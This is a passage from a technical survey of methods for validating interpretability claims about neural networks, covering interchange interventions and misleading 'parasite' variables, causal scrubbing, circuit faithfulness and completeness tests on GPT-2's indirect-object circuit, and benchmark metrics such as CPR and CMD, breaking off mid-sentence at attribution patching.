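- **Discrimination.** There is a discriminative direction with a threshold d. All inputs with the feature project above d, and all inputs without it project below −d.
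- **Sufficient separation.** The two directions do not lie along the same line, and gap/spread > (reach + t)/(2d).

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between an input's position on the steering direction and the nearer threshold. *Spread* is the largest difference on the discriminative direction between inputs of the same class. *Reach* is the largest distance of any input from zero on the steering direction.

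For example, suppose that feminine subjects lie between 2.1 and 2.3 on a gender direction and masculine subjects lie between −2.3 and −2.1, so we can set d = 2. On a perpendicular direction for the verb, values below −1 produce a singular verb and values above 1 produce a plural one. All the subjects are singular and lie between −1.5 and −1.4 on this direction. The gap is 0.4, the spread is 0.2 and the reach is 1.5. The left side of the third condition is therefore 2 and the right side is 0.625, so the condition holds.

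Suppose the alignment now adds any difference in gender to the verb direction. Swapping from a feminine source into a masculine base adds at least 4.2, which moves the base from about −1.5 to at least 2.7 and makes the verb plural. A swap between two subjects of the same gender adds at most 0.2, so the verb stays singular.

The proof also requires that the network already give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. A network that produces normal English doesn't use plural verbs after "the woman", so the gender experiment required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender leave the verb's odds unchanged.

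A rotation must read and write along the same direction, which makes parasites harder to construct. The paper's theorem for rotations requires d to exceed reach + t and limits how much inputs of the same class may vary. The example fails the first requirement, since d is 2 and reach + t is 2.5. But the theorem shows that rotations can produce parasites when the classes are far enough apart.

Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment for Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, to make verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The alignment was a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. It had a strong effect on held-out sentences across layers, while rotations alone had a weaker effect.

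They then moved activations around the two-dimensional plane the alignment had found and recorded how the verb changed. Gender varied along one diagonal and the verb's number along the other. When they trained an alignment on real subject-verb agreement, the inputs instead lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

The effect also appears outside Pythia. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best alignment of this kind changed the relative odds of the two verb forms by a factor of about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 12 and 13, so a plain rotation did just as well.

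### The carry digit

The idea that English verbs agree with gender is easy to dismiss. A parasite is more worrying when it looks like a plausible explanation. Sutter and colleagues found one like this in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy.

A natural hypothesis is that Llama adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a 1, and uses this to compute the tens digit. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed held-out tests.

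Two results suggest that this plane is a parasite. First, it has the same geometry as in the gender task, with the carry varying along one diagonal and the answer changing along the other. Second, the researchers could train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Correct addition never requires adding 7 when the ones digits carry, so success with 10 isn't good evidence that Llama uses this plane to carry.

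The third reason is that ablating the plane reduced Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. As a control, ablating random planes at the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials. Removing the carry plane therefore did slightly more damage than removing a typical random plane, but far less than one would expect if Llama depended on it to carry. The researchers treat this result as strong evidence rather than proof, because later components can compensate for an ablated one (self-repair).

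This case is less clear than the one with gender. The carry determines the tens digit, so Llama needs some equivalent of it, and the researchers note that it could be encoded nonlinearly. Their definition also requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term they leave partly informal. There is good evidence that Llama doesn't need this particular plane, but that evidence doesn't show how Llama carries.

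### From a false dependence to a false separation

These alignments imply a dependence that the network lacks in ordinary use, which is the opposite of a false independence claim. But they often produce false independence claims too, because a high-level model usually implies that the route it describes is the only one.

Suppose the high-level model of the copying network is x → V → y, and the alignment pairs V with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. All interchange interventions on V succeed, but the output also depends on h₃. If we set h₃ to 0 on the input 1, the output falls from 1 to 0, even though V hasn't changed. The successful interventions make it look as though everything outside V can be ignored, so the false claim about V leads to a false claim that h₃ is irrelevant.

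If Llama doesn't use the carry plane, it is false that the ones digits affect the tens digit only through that plane, and someone who monitored the plane for arithmetic errors would be watching the wrong activations. The gender model is wrong in a different way. It has no arrow from the subject's grammatical number to the verb, which implies that the number doesn't affect the verb. All the subjects in the experiment were singular, so no swap could have revealed the error.

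A researcher who claims only that intervening on a direction can steer the output avoids this problem, because that claim doesn't imply that anything else is irrelevant.

### Checking a learned alignment

One way to catch a misleading alignment is to check the states that its swaps create. Sutter and colleagues discuss 2025 work by Grant and others on *divergent representations*, in which an intervention activates directions that are inactive in normal use. Grant and others distinguish harmless divergence, which stays in directions that don't affect the output, from pernicious divergence, which activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The swap in the copying network causes pernicious divergence because it sets h₂, which is otherwise always 0, to 2.

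Parasite features can be harder to spot this way. Plural subjects normally activate the direction for plural verbs, so a swap along that direction may produce a state that looks ordinary and is unusual only because it came from a singular subject.

Restricting the map makes it harder for the search to create a variable. For example, a search limited to rotations failed to find the carry. But the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP came from a rotation, so limiting the map to rotations isn't enough to prevent the problem.

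**Held-out inputs** expose alignments that fit only their training data. When *Interpretability at Scale* trained an alignment on the first layer of a randomly initialised version of LLaMA, Alpaca's model family, the IIA reached 69%, compared with 66% for always predicting the most common answer. The IIA fell to 0% on new prompts and output formats. But the parasites in Pythia and Llama passed their held-out tests because the directions they connect are real and generalise well.

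**Random-network controls** measure how much the search can achieve without learned structure. The original DAS paper found that the search couldn't raise the IIA on small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. The control should therefore be the same size as the trained network and use the same kind of map. Such a control still can't rule out parasites, since training may create the directions they rely on.

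**Ablation** tests whether the network needs the activations, but the result depends on how much the researcher removes. In the copying network, removing only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 0 for every input. The direction therefore looks essential, although the network doesn't use it. Removing both h₁ and h₂ leaves (0, 0, x), which still gives the correct output. Researchers should remove the whole plane that contains the discriminative and steering directions, as Sutter and colleagues did for the carry.

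By these standards, the Alpaca result is stronger than the carry result. The search used rotations in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching, and the alignments also worked on new prompts and price ranges. But this evidence doesn't rule out a parasitic variable that depends on a genuine comparison and pushes the answer towards "yes" or "no". A more direct test would be to remove the directions for one comparison, along with any direction they write to, and check whether Alpaca starts to misjudge prices on that side of the range.

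## Causal scrubbing: testing independence claims by resampling

Interchange interventions test whether a swap changes the output in the way a high-level model predicts, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should change nothing. A researcher scrambles details that are irrelevant according to the high-level model and checks whether the network still performs as well. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. Their algorithm scrambles all such details at once and produces a single score for the whole explanation.

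### The algorithm

The researcher starts with a hypothesis, which consists of a high-level model and an alignment. The test also needs a dataset and a measure of performance, usually the loss, which is low when the network's predictions are good. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a base input from the dataset and keep its correct label for scoring.
2. Take each component that feeds the output and stands for a high-level variable. Draw a source input for it at random from those on which that variable has the same value as on the base.
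3. Draw one more source from the whole dataset, and use it for all the components that feed the output but have no place in the hypothesis.
4. If the hypothesis also covers how a component from step 2 gets its value, treat that component's source as a new base and repeat steps 2 and 3 one level down. If not, run the component on its source.
5. Compute the output from this mixture of inputs, and average the loss over many bases.

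When a component feeds two others, the algorithm can compute its output from a different source input for each. It therefore treats the network as a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the components along it.

The AND network shows which claim each draw tests. In this network, N₁ = a, N₂ = b AND N₁, and the output is N₁ AND N₂. The high-level model has V₁ = a and V₂ = b, with no arrow between V₁ and V₂.

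| Resampled component | Source agrees with the base on | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| N₁, where it feeds the output | a | N₁ carries nothing that matters except a (screening off) |
| N₂ | b | N₂ carries nothing that matters except b (screening off) |
| N₁, where it feeds N₂ | nothing | V₁ has no direct effect on V₂ (missing arrow) |

The scrubbed output is a AND b AND a′, where a′ is the value from the third draw. It is wrong when a and b are both 1 and a′ is 0, which happens in one run in eight. If we add the missing arrow, so that V₂ = b AND V₁, the sources for N₂ must agree with the base on a AND b, and the scrubbed network is always right.

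Scrubbing also shows that the coarse variable fails in the network that finds the larger of two numbers. The first number is larger in both (5, 3) and (9, 1), so copying the first two neurons' activations from a run on (9, 1) into a run on (5, 3) should leave the output unchanged, but it rises from 5 to 8.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood's simplest case study concerns a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings, the model is right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003.

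The researchers had already examined the network by hand and thought it ran two tests. The *count test* checks that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The *depth test* reads the string from right to left and checks that each opening parenthesis matches a closing one already read. The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the depth test. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer. The researchers proposed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the count test, that head 2.1 outputs the result of the depth test, and that the network classifies a string as balanced if it passes both.

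To score a hypothesis, they used

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original),

where L_original is the network's normal loss and L_shuffled is its loss when the labels are randomly shuffled.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads report the count test, one the depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but the counting heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
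| Adds where the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adds instead how the depth head checks each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The scores fall as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added detail permits more swaps. The most detailed version combines up to 51 different inputs in one run. Redwood Research concluded that this version was subtly wrong in several ways.

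One of the hypothesis's errors is that it treats the two tests as separate. If head 2.0 depended only on the count test, it would push towards "balanced" on strings that fail only the depth test, but it pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of them. Head 2.1 was also imperfect, and sometimes pushed towards "balanced" on strings that fail both tests. The researchers had some initial evidence that another head, 1.1, detects certain depth failures and passes this information to head 2.0. The hypothesis still scored 93%. Few random strings pass the count test and fail the depth test, so resampling seldom produced the combinations that would have revealed this error.

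### What the percentage hides

The 72% for the full hypothesis sounds respectable, but its loss of 1.22 is worse than that of a program that ignores the string. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A program that always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57.

On Redwood's scale, this program recovers 87% of the performance. High scores are easy to get on this scale because the network is extremely confident, so shuffling the labels produces a very high loss, and almost any program does well by comparison.

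The researchers later acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison. They still think the explanation is meaningful, because overconfident mistakes greatly increase the scrubbed network's loss, and rescaling its confidence would probably bring that loss below the constant program's. The accuracy figures partly support this, since the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. But an 8-point advantage is a much weaker result than "72% recovered" suggests.

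The meaning of a middling score is also unclear. A few months after publication, one author wrote in a comment, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation that scores 50% could be mostly right but missing some minor factors, or it could be basically wrong. The same author suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

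### Induction heads

The other case study tested a well-known explanation of how language models continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an *induction head* at the second "Ada" finds the word that followed the first one and predicts "Lovelace". Like any attention head, it compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, then copies a *value* from wherever the two match.

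In the standard account, a first-layer head writes the identity of the previous token at each position. The induction head's keys depend only on this previous-token head, while its queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves. The account therefore implies that the keys, queries and values are all independent of the other first-layer heads.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested these claims on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The experiments used web text ending in tokens for which induction is often helpful. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads were run on unrelated text. The paper measured how much of this 0.053 gap each hypothesis recovered, first scrubbing the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately and then all three together.

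| What may affect the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, but only through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Same, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

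The standard account's biggest error was about the queries. Cutting them off from the first layer removed about half of the induction heads' contribution, so the account leaves out an important arrow. Each claim tested alone recovered at least 51%, but the three together recovered only 35%.

The hypothesis that scored 91% left four heads intact, so it made no claim about what they do. Three of them mostly attend to copies of the current token. The researchers also tested a more specific hypothesis, in which these three heads behave, for the queries, as if they attended only to the current token. This version returned to the three-token account of the keys and scored 86%. Distinguishing typical from atypical attention in the previous-token head raised the score to 89%.

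These percentages aren't comparable with those for the parentheses, where the 0% baseline was shuffled labels. Here 0% means that the induction heads contribute nothing useful, which makes a high percentage much harder to reach.

### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can also pass with a perfect score. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues tested correct and incorrect hypotheses about small computations they had built and understood. The method often worked well. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, they tested all 24 possible orderings as hypotheses, and the loss rose with the number of incorrect steps in the hypothesis.

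It failed on a program that adds up a list of numbers and then adds 2 by mistake. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The correct label is the sum without the extra 2, so the program's average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, which lets scrubbing replace it with the last number from another list:

| Last number | Replacement | Probability | Error after scrubbing |
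|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ¼ | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | ¼ | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | ¼ | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | ¼ | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, even though half the replacements change the output. This can happen when the network already makes mistakes, because some replacements correct them. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise caution with networks that do poorly on the task.

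Something similar happened by accident in the parentheses study. In an early version of the claim about the depth head, the researchers resampled the head's input at each position from a different string, and recovered 77%. They then split each position's input into several parts and resampled each part separately. This added independence claims and permitted more swaps, so the score should have fallen, but it rose to 84%. It rose because some strings that passed the depth test at a position still carried a signal for "unbalanced" there, and mixing parts from different strings diluted that signal. The researchers did not consider the improvement legitimate.

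Redwood Research describes another way an explanation can score better than it should. Networks sometimes have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. If an explanation omits these components and the dataset contains only inputs where the rule works, scrubbing them makes the rule look stronger than it is, which can offset the effect of other omissions on the score.

One remedy is to compare losses one input at a time. In the example with the extra 2, the average absolute change in the error is 1, so the false hypothesis no longer looks perfect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses this kind of scale to evaluate the standard account of induction heads. A hypothesis scores 100% only if the loss on every example stays unchanged.

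In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one commenter proposed ignoring the labels and comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's. The reply was that a researcher may want to explain only average performance, and then shouldn't have to account for random noise inside the network. The commenter answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may be crucial on another. The stricter comparison seems right for testing independence claims, because a missing arrow rules out even effects that average out.

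Another proposal is to let an adversary choose the worst swaps that the hypothesis permits. In the example, the adversary would always insert 1, which would raise the average error from 2 to 3. In the parentheses study, an adversary could choose to resample the parts together, which would return the score to 77%. However, a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

None of these remedies helps with a hypothesis that is too vague. A hypothesis with one variable for "the sorted list" passes whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. This is harmless as long as nobody reads the hypothesis as a claim about the steps in between.

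### Where scrubbing and interchange interventions disagree

Scrubbing uses the high-level model only to determine which swaps to make and never compares its output with the network's, so a hypothesis that permits no swaps always passes. Suppose we claim that N₁ and N₂ in the AND network both carry the whole input (a, b), and that the output takes a from N₁ and b from N₂, but we make no claim about how N₂ gets its value. Only identical inputs agree on both a and b, so scrubbing changes nothing and the score is 100%. An interchange intervention can refute the claim. With (1, 1) as the base, copying N₂ from the source (0, 1) should leave the output at 1, but the network outputs 0.

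In other cases scrubbing is stricter, because it splits the network into a tree. Suppose an activation N holds two coin flips, v and r. One later unit computes P = v + r, another computes Q = r, and the output is P − Q, which always equals v. The hypothesis is that only v matters in N. Interchange interventions on N support this, because the same r reaches both units and cancels. Scrubbing can give P and Q different sources that agree only on v. The output becomes v + r − r′, which is wrong half the time. Whether the hypothesis should be rejected depends on its use. It is good enough for overwriting N as a whole, but it would mislead someone who plans to edit only the path to P. Swapping P alone would also reveal the problem, but the researcher would have to think of trying it.

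The tree can become very large. If each layer has two components and each of them feeds both components in the next layer, the number of paths doubles with every layer. The computation needed for scrubbing can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, whereas a single interchange intervention takes about as much computation as an ordinary run.

The choice of sources affects both methods. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify how to choose them, whereas causal scrubbing draws them from the dataset, subject to the required agreement. This keeps the combinations of values that each high-level variable receives as common as they are in the dataset, but the dataset also limits what the test can find.

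Suppose the dataset for the AND network contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the hypothesis is only that N₁ carries a and N₂ carries b. Any source that agrees with the base on b also agrees on a, so the scrubbed network is always right. If the hypothesis also covers where N₂ gets its value, scrubbing resamples the connection from N₁ to N₂ separately, and the output is wrong a quarter of the time. The more detailed hypothesis fails because it lets scrubbing test the missing arrow from N₁ to N₂.

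With real text, scrubbing may have no other input to swap in. Redwood Research notes that if a hypothesis requires particular names at six particular positions, a large collection of web text probably contains only one such passage. The method also doesn't allow swaps between inputs that agree only approximately, which makes it awkward for continuous quantities. The researchers experimented with a generalised version that allows such swaps, but some conceptual problems remained.

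The choice of replacement made a large difference for the circuit that completes sentences with the name that occurs only once. Variengien, one of the researchers who proposed the circuit, later scrubbed it. The scrubbed network kept 50% of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name when all MLP layers were left available, and 22% under a stricter hypothesis about which paths matter. The original test, which used mean ablation, had given 87%. Variengien attributes the gap to two differences between the tests. Resampling was more destructive than mean ablation here, and scrubbing tested individual paths, whereas the original test removed whole components. The results also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points around the 50%. Variengien concluded that the explanation was less good than it had seemed, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on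 the original paper's claims.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Causal scrubbing is still a standard reference. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues listed causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

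The full algorithm seems to have caught on much less than the idea of resampling. Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, wrote in a later review that there had been little follow-up. He thinks researchers have little incentive to use the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad. The poor scores were also part of why the Redwood team gave up interpretability research a few months after publication. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small networks, including one trained on modular arithmetic, whose published explanation held up.

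Mean ablation also remains in use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and the circuits are unusually small and readable. They validated the circuits with mean ablation. Each circuit still performed its task when they ablated all the neurons outside it, and ablating the circuit itself severely harmed performance.

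## Circuits and the claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant

Ablating everything outside a circuit, as Gao and colleagues did, is much simpler than causal scrubbing because it requires no account of what the components compute, but it also tests less. A researcher who proposes a circuit makes two independence claims: that the components outside the circuit don't matter for the task, and that the connections (*edges*) missing from it carry nothing the task needs.

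The claim about edges requires its own test. Ablating a component (a *node*) changes its contribution to every later component, whereas ablating an edge changes one component's contribution to only one later component. Suppose a circuit has heads A, B and C, with the edges A → B and B → C. Ablating every other node leaves the direct edge A → C intact, so the test can't show whether that edge matters. In the AND network, there are no other nodes to ablate, so the circuit passes perfectly even though it omits the edge from N₁ to N₂.

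### Circuit faithfulness

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define circuit faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated).

Each term is a score on the task. *Circuit* is the score with the complement ablated, *ablated* is the score with everything ablated, and *full* is the score of the intact network. Researchers often use the *logit difference* as this score, which is the network's raw output (logit) for the right answer minus its logit for a wrong one.

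Suppose a network scores 0.5 with everything ablated. Component A adds 3, B adds 1, and N subtracts 1, so the full network scores 3.5.

| Circuit | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0% |
| A and N | 2.5 | 67% |
| A | 3.5 | 100% |
| A and B | 4.5 | 133% |
| A, B and N | 3.5 | 100% |

The circuit with A and B scores above 100% because it leaves out N, which pushes the output away from the right answer. The circuit with A alone scores 100% because the errors from leaving out B and N cancel, even though ablating either one in the full network would change the score by 1.

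### The indirect-object circuit

The main test case for these ideas is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It completes a sentence with whichever of two names occurs only once. The task is called *indirect object identification* because that name is the indirect object, like Mary in the earlier example, where John handed a drink to her. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which fall into seven groups.

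| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
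| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced each head's output with the one it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along direct paths to the part of the network under study. They kept the heads whose replacement had a large effect on the logit difference, then looked for the heads that influenced those.

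The full network's average logit difference was 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full network's. This percentage doesn't subtract the fully ablated network's score. With both negative name movers removed, the circuit scored 4.07, or 114% of the full network's score.

Wang and colleagues recognised that faithfulness wasn't enough. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that lists only C₁ falsely implies that C₂ doesn't matter. They therefore added a second criterion, *completeness*, which requires the circuit C and the full network M to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

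|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference. C₁ fails when K is all of C₁, because nothing then remains of the circuit while the network still works.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tested a sample. The differences between the circuit and the full network were small after removing random subsets or whole groups of heads from both. But a search that added heads to the removed set one at a time to increase the difference found sets for which it reached 3.09, almost as large as the full network's logit difference. One such set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Someone who used the circuit to predict the effect of removing such a set could be badly wrong.

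The completeness test also showed that a worse explanation can have a better faithfulness score. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full network, closer than the 26-head circuit. Yet even testing random subsets of its heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

*Minimality* tests for the opposite error, which is including components that don't matter. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v in addition to K noticeably changes the circuit's score. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. One backup head passed when removing it changed the score from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the full network's logit difference.

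The circuit doesn't cover the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer other than the first had little effect, but removing all of them except the first reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so GPT-2 then favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the MLPs, and the figure of 1.1% of head–position pairs is not the share of the network that matters.

The explanation did make a successful prediction. If GPT-2 works by ruling out whichever name occurs twice, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

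### How far the score depends on the test

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such scores depend on the method of ablation. They identified six choices:

- the size of the components, such as heads, neurons or whole layers
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths
- what to put in their place
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at those the explanation specifies
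- whether to disrupt a normal input or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

A later study retested the indirect-object circuit. The original test ablated nodes at specific token positions by replacing their activations with averages. The study varied whether nodes or edges were ablated, what replaced their activations, and which token positions were included. These changes moved some scores above 100% and others below 0%, where a negative score means the circuit favoured the wrong name. Details of the sentences and the averaging also affected the scores.

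| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower (statistically significant only for nodes) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

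The last change matters because the full network scores close to zero on some sentences. Suppose it scores 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. In the real data, a few sentences had percentages in the tens of thousands. Even without these outliers, the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences.

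Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One completes Python function documentation in a small attention-only transformer. Its discoverers had specified edges and token positions but tested neither. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit scored much higher with mean ablation than with resampling. Restricting the ablation to the specified positions also changed the scores greatly.

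The other circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resampling, it never gave the right answer, because each replacement came from an athlete in a different sport and so carried evidence for a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original study, whose purpose was to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the whole circuit.

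### Whether different ablations ask different questions

One reply is that a circuit is always relative to a task and a contrast, so two ablations that give different scores may both be right. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge looks irrelevant, but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge looks essential.

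An earlier study compared the results of three automatic circuit-finding methods with the edges that matter under zero ablation, although the methods themselves used or approximated resampling. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges that matter under resampling as the standard and applied all three methods to edges. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

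Wang and colleagues' mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so their circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between the names. Zero ablation would also test how the model determines that a name should come next. Mueller and colleagues add that replacing a name with a random one changes the task again, this time to preferring the right name over a random one.

This is a good reason not to expect a single correct score, but it also narrows the independence claim. The parts of GPT-2 outside the indirect-object circuit may be irrelevant to which name it chooses, given that it will produce a name, but still affect whether it produces one. Anyone who reuses the circuit therefore has to state that the independence claim assumes GPT-2 will produce a name.

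The reply also doesn't explain all the variation. Some of it comes from measurement choices, such as how many sentences are used to compute a mean, which don't change the question being asked about GPT-2. A circuit specified by edges and token positions should also be tested at those edges and positions. On that test, the indirect-object circuit's median score was well over 100%, so the edges left out of the circuit together normally reduce the preference for the right name. The claim that they carry nothing relevant is therefore false under that ablation.

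*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) tries to make the choice of ablation less arbitrary by replacing a component with whichever constant harms the network's performance least. This is a demanding test of whether the component matters, because performance falls only if no constant can stand in for it. But if performance doesn't fall, the network may still need the component to supply a constant.

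Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, search for a circuit without contrasting inputs. They compute how the loss responds to small changes in the network's weights, average this over paraphrases of each prompt, and look for patterns shared across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the ten heads they ranked highest for the indirect-object task all belonged to the known circuit. However, their evaluation still replaces activations with those from corrupted inputs, so the contrast affects the evaluation result.

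### The benchmark's two scores

The 2025 benchmark addresses this lack of a standard by specifying many of the choices. It pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual input, uses the logit difference as its score, and measures a circuit's size by its share of the network's edges. This makes methods comparable, although the results still depend on which counterfactual inputs were chosen.

Mueller and colleagues also argue that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help with a task, while others wanted every component that affects it. The benchmark therefore has two measures. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, then

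CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. In practice, the benchmark estimates both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%. CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio) rewards high performance, including performance above that of the full network. CMD (the integrated circuit–model distance) penalises any deviation from the full network, so 0 is perfect.

CMD is more relevant than CPR to independence claims, because a method can raise CPR by leaving out components that work against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark, in which the best CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task was 2.43. Averaged over sizes, those circuits scored 243%, so the parts they left out had a large combined effect. The same method, which averages the rankings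 of four others, had a CMD of 0.03. The two figures can't describe the same circuits, because CMD is always at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1, which here is 1.43.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding negative components, since adding these to a small circuit lowers its faithfulness. In the invented network, adding N to A does lower the score, from 100% to 67%. But adding B to A first raises it to 133%, which is just as far from 100%. CMD therefore penalises both orders equally here, while CPR gives a better score when B is added first.

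*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out a different weakness in CMD. Both measures weight the step from 1% to 2% of the network the same as the step from 50% to 51%. A method whose circuits recover nothing below 2% of the edges and everything above that would have a CMD of only 0.02, equal to the best result on the GPT-2 task. Random circuits score 0.75 on this task, the same estimate one would get if circuits of up to half the network recovered nothing.

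Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose a summary that gives small circuits more weight. They also add a measure called *kill*:

kill = (full − score with the circuit itself ablated) / (full − ablated).

In the network with two copies of a mechanism, C₁ has a faithfulness of 100% and a kill score of 0%, because C₂ still does the task when C₁ is removed. The kill test is a version of the completeness test that takes less compute and removes the whole circuit at once. It can reveal a working copy outside the circuit but may miss failures that appear only when part of the circuit is removed.

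The rules for choosing edges can also introduce false claims. One successful team in the competition discarded edges that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. Arad and colleagues suggest that this makes the circuits behave more like the full network, possibly by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. But a discarded edge can matter on nearly every input even though its average effect is small.

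### Effects that gradients miss

Ablating components one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Researchers therefore often use *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation as

(replacement value − original value) × slope,

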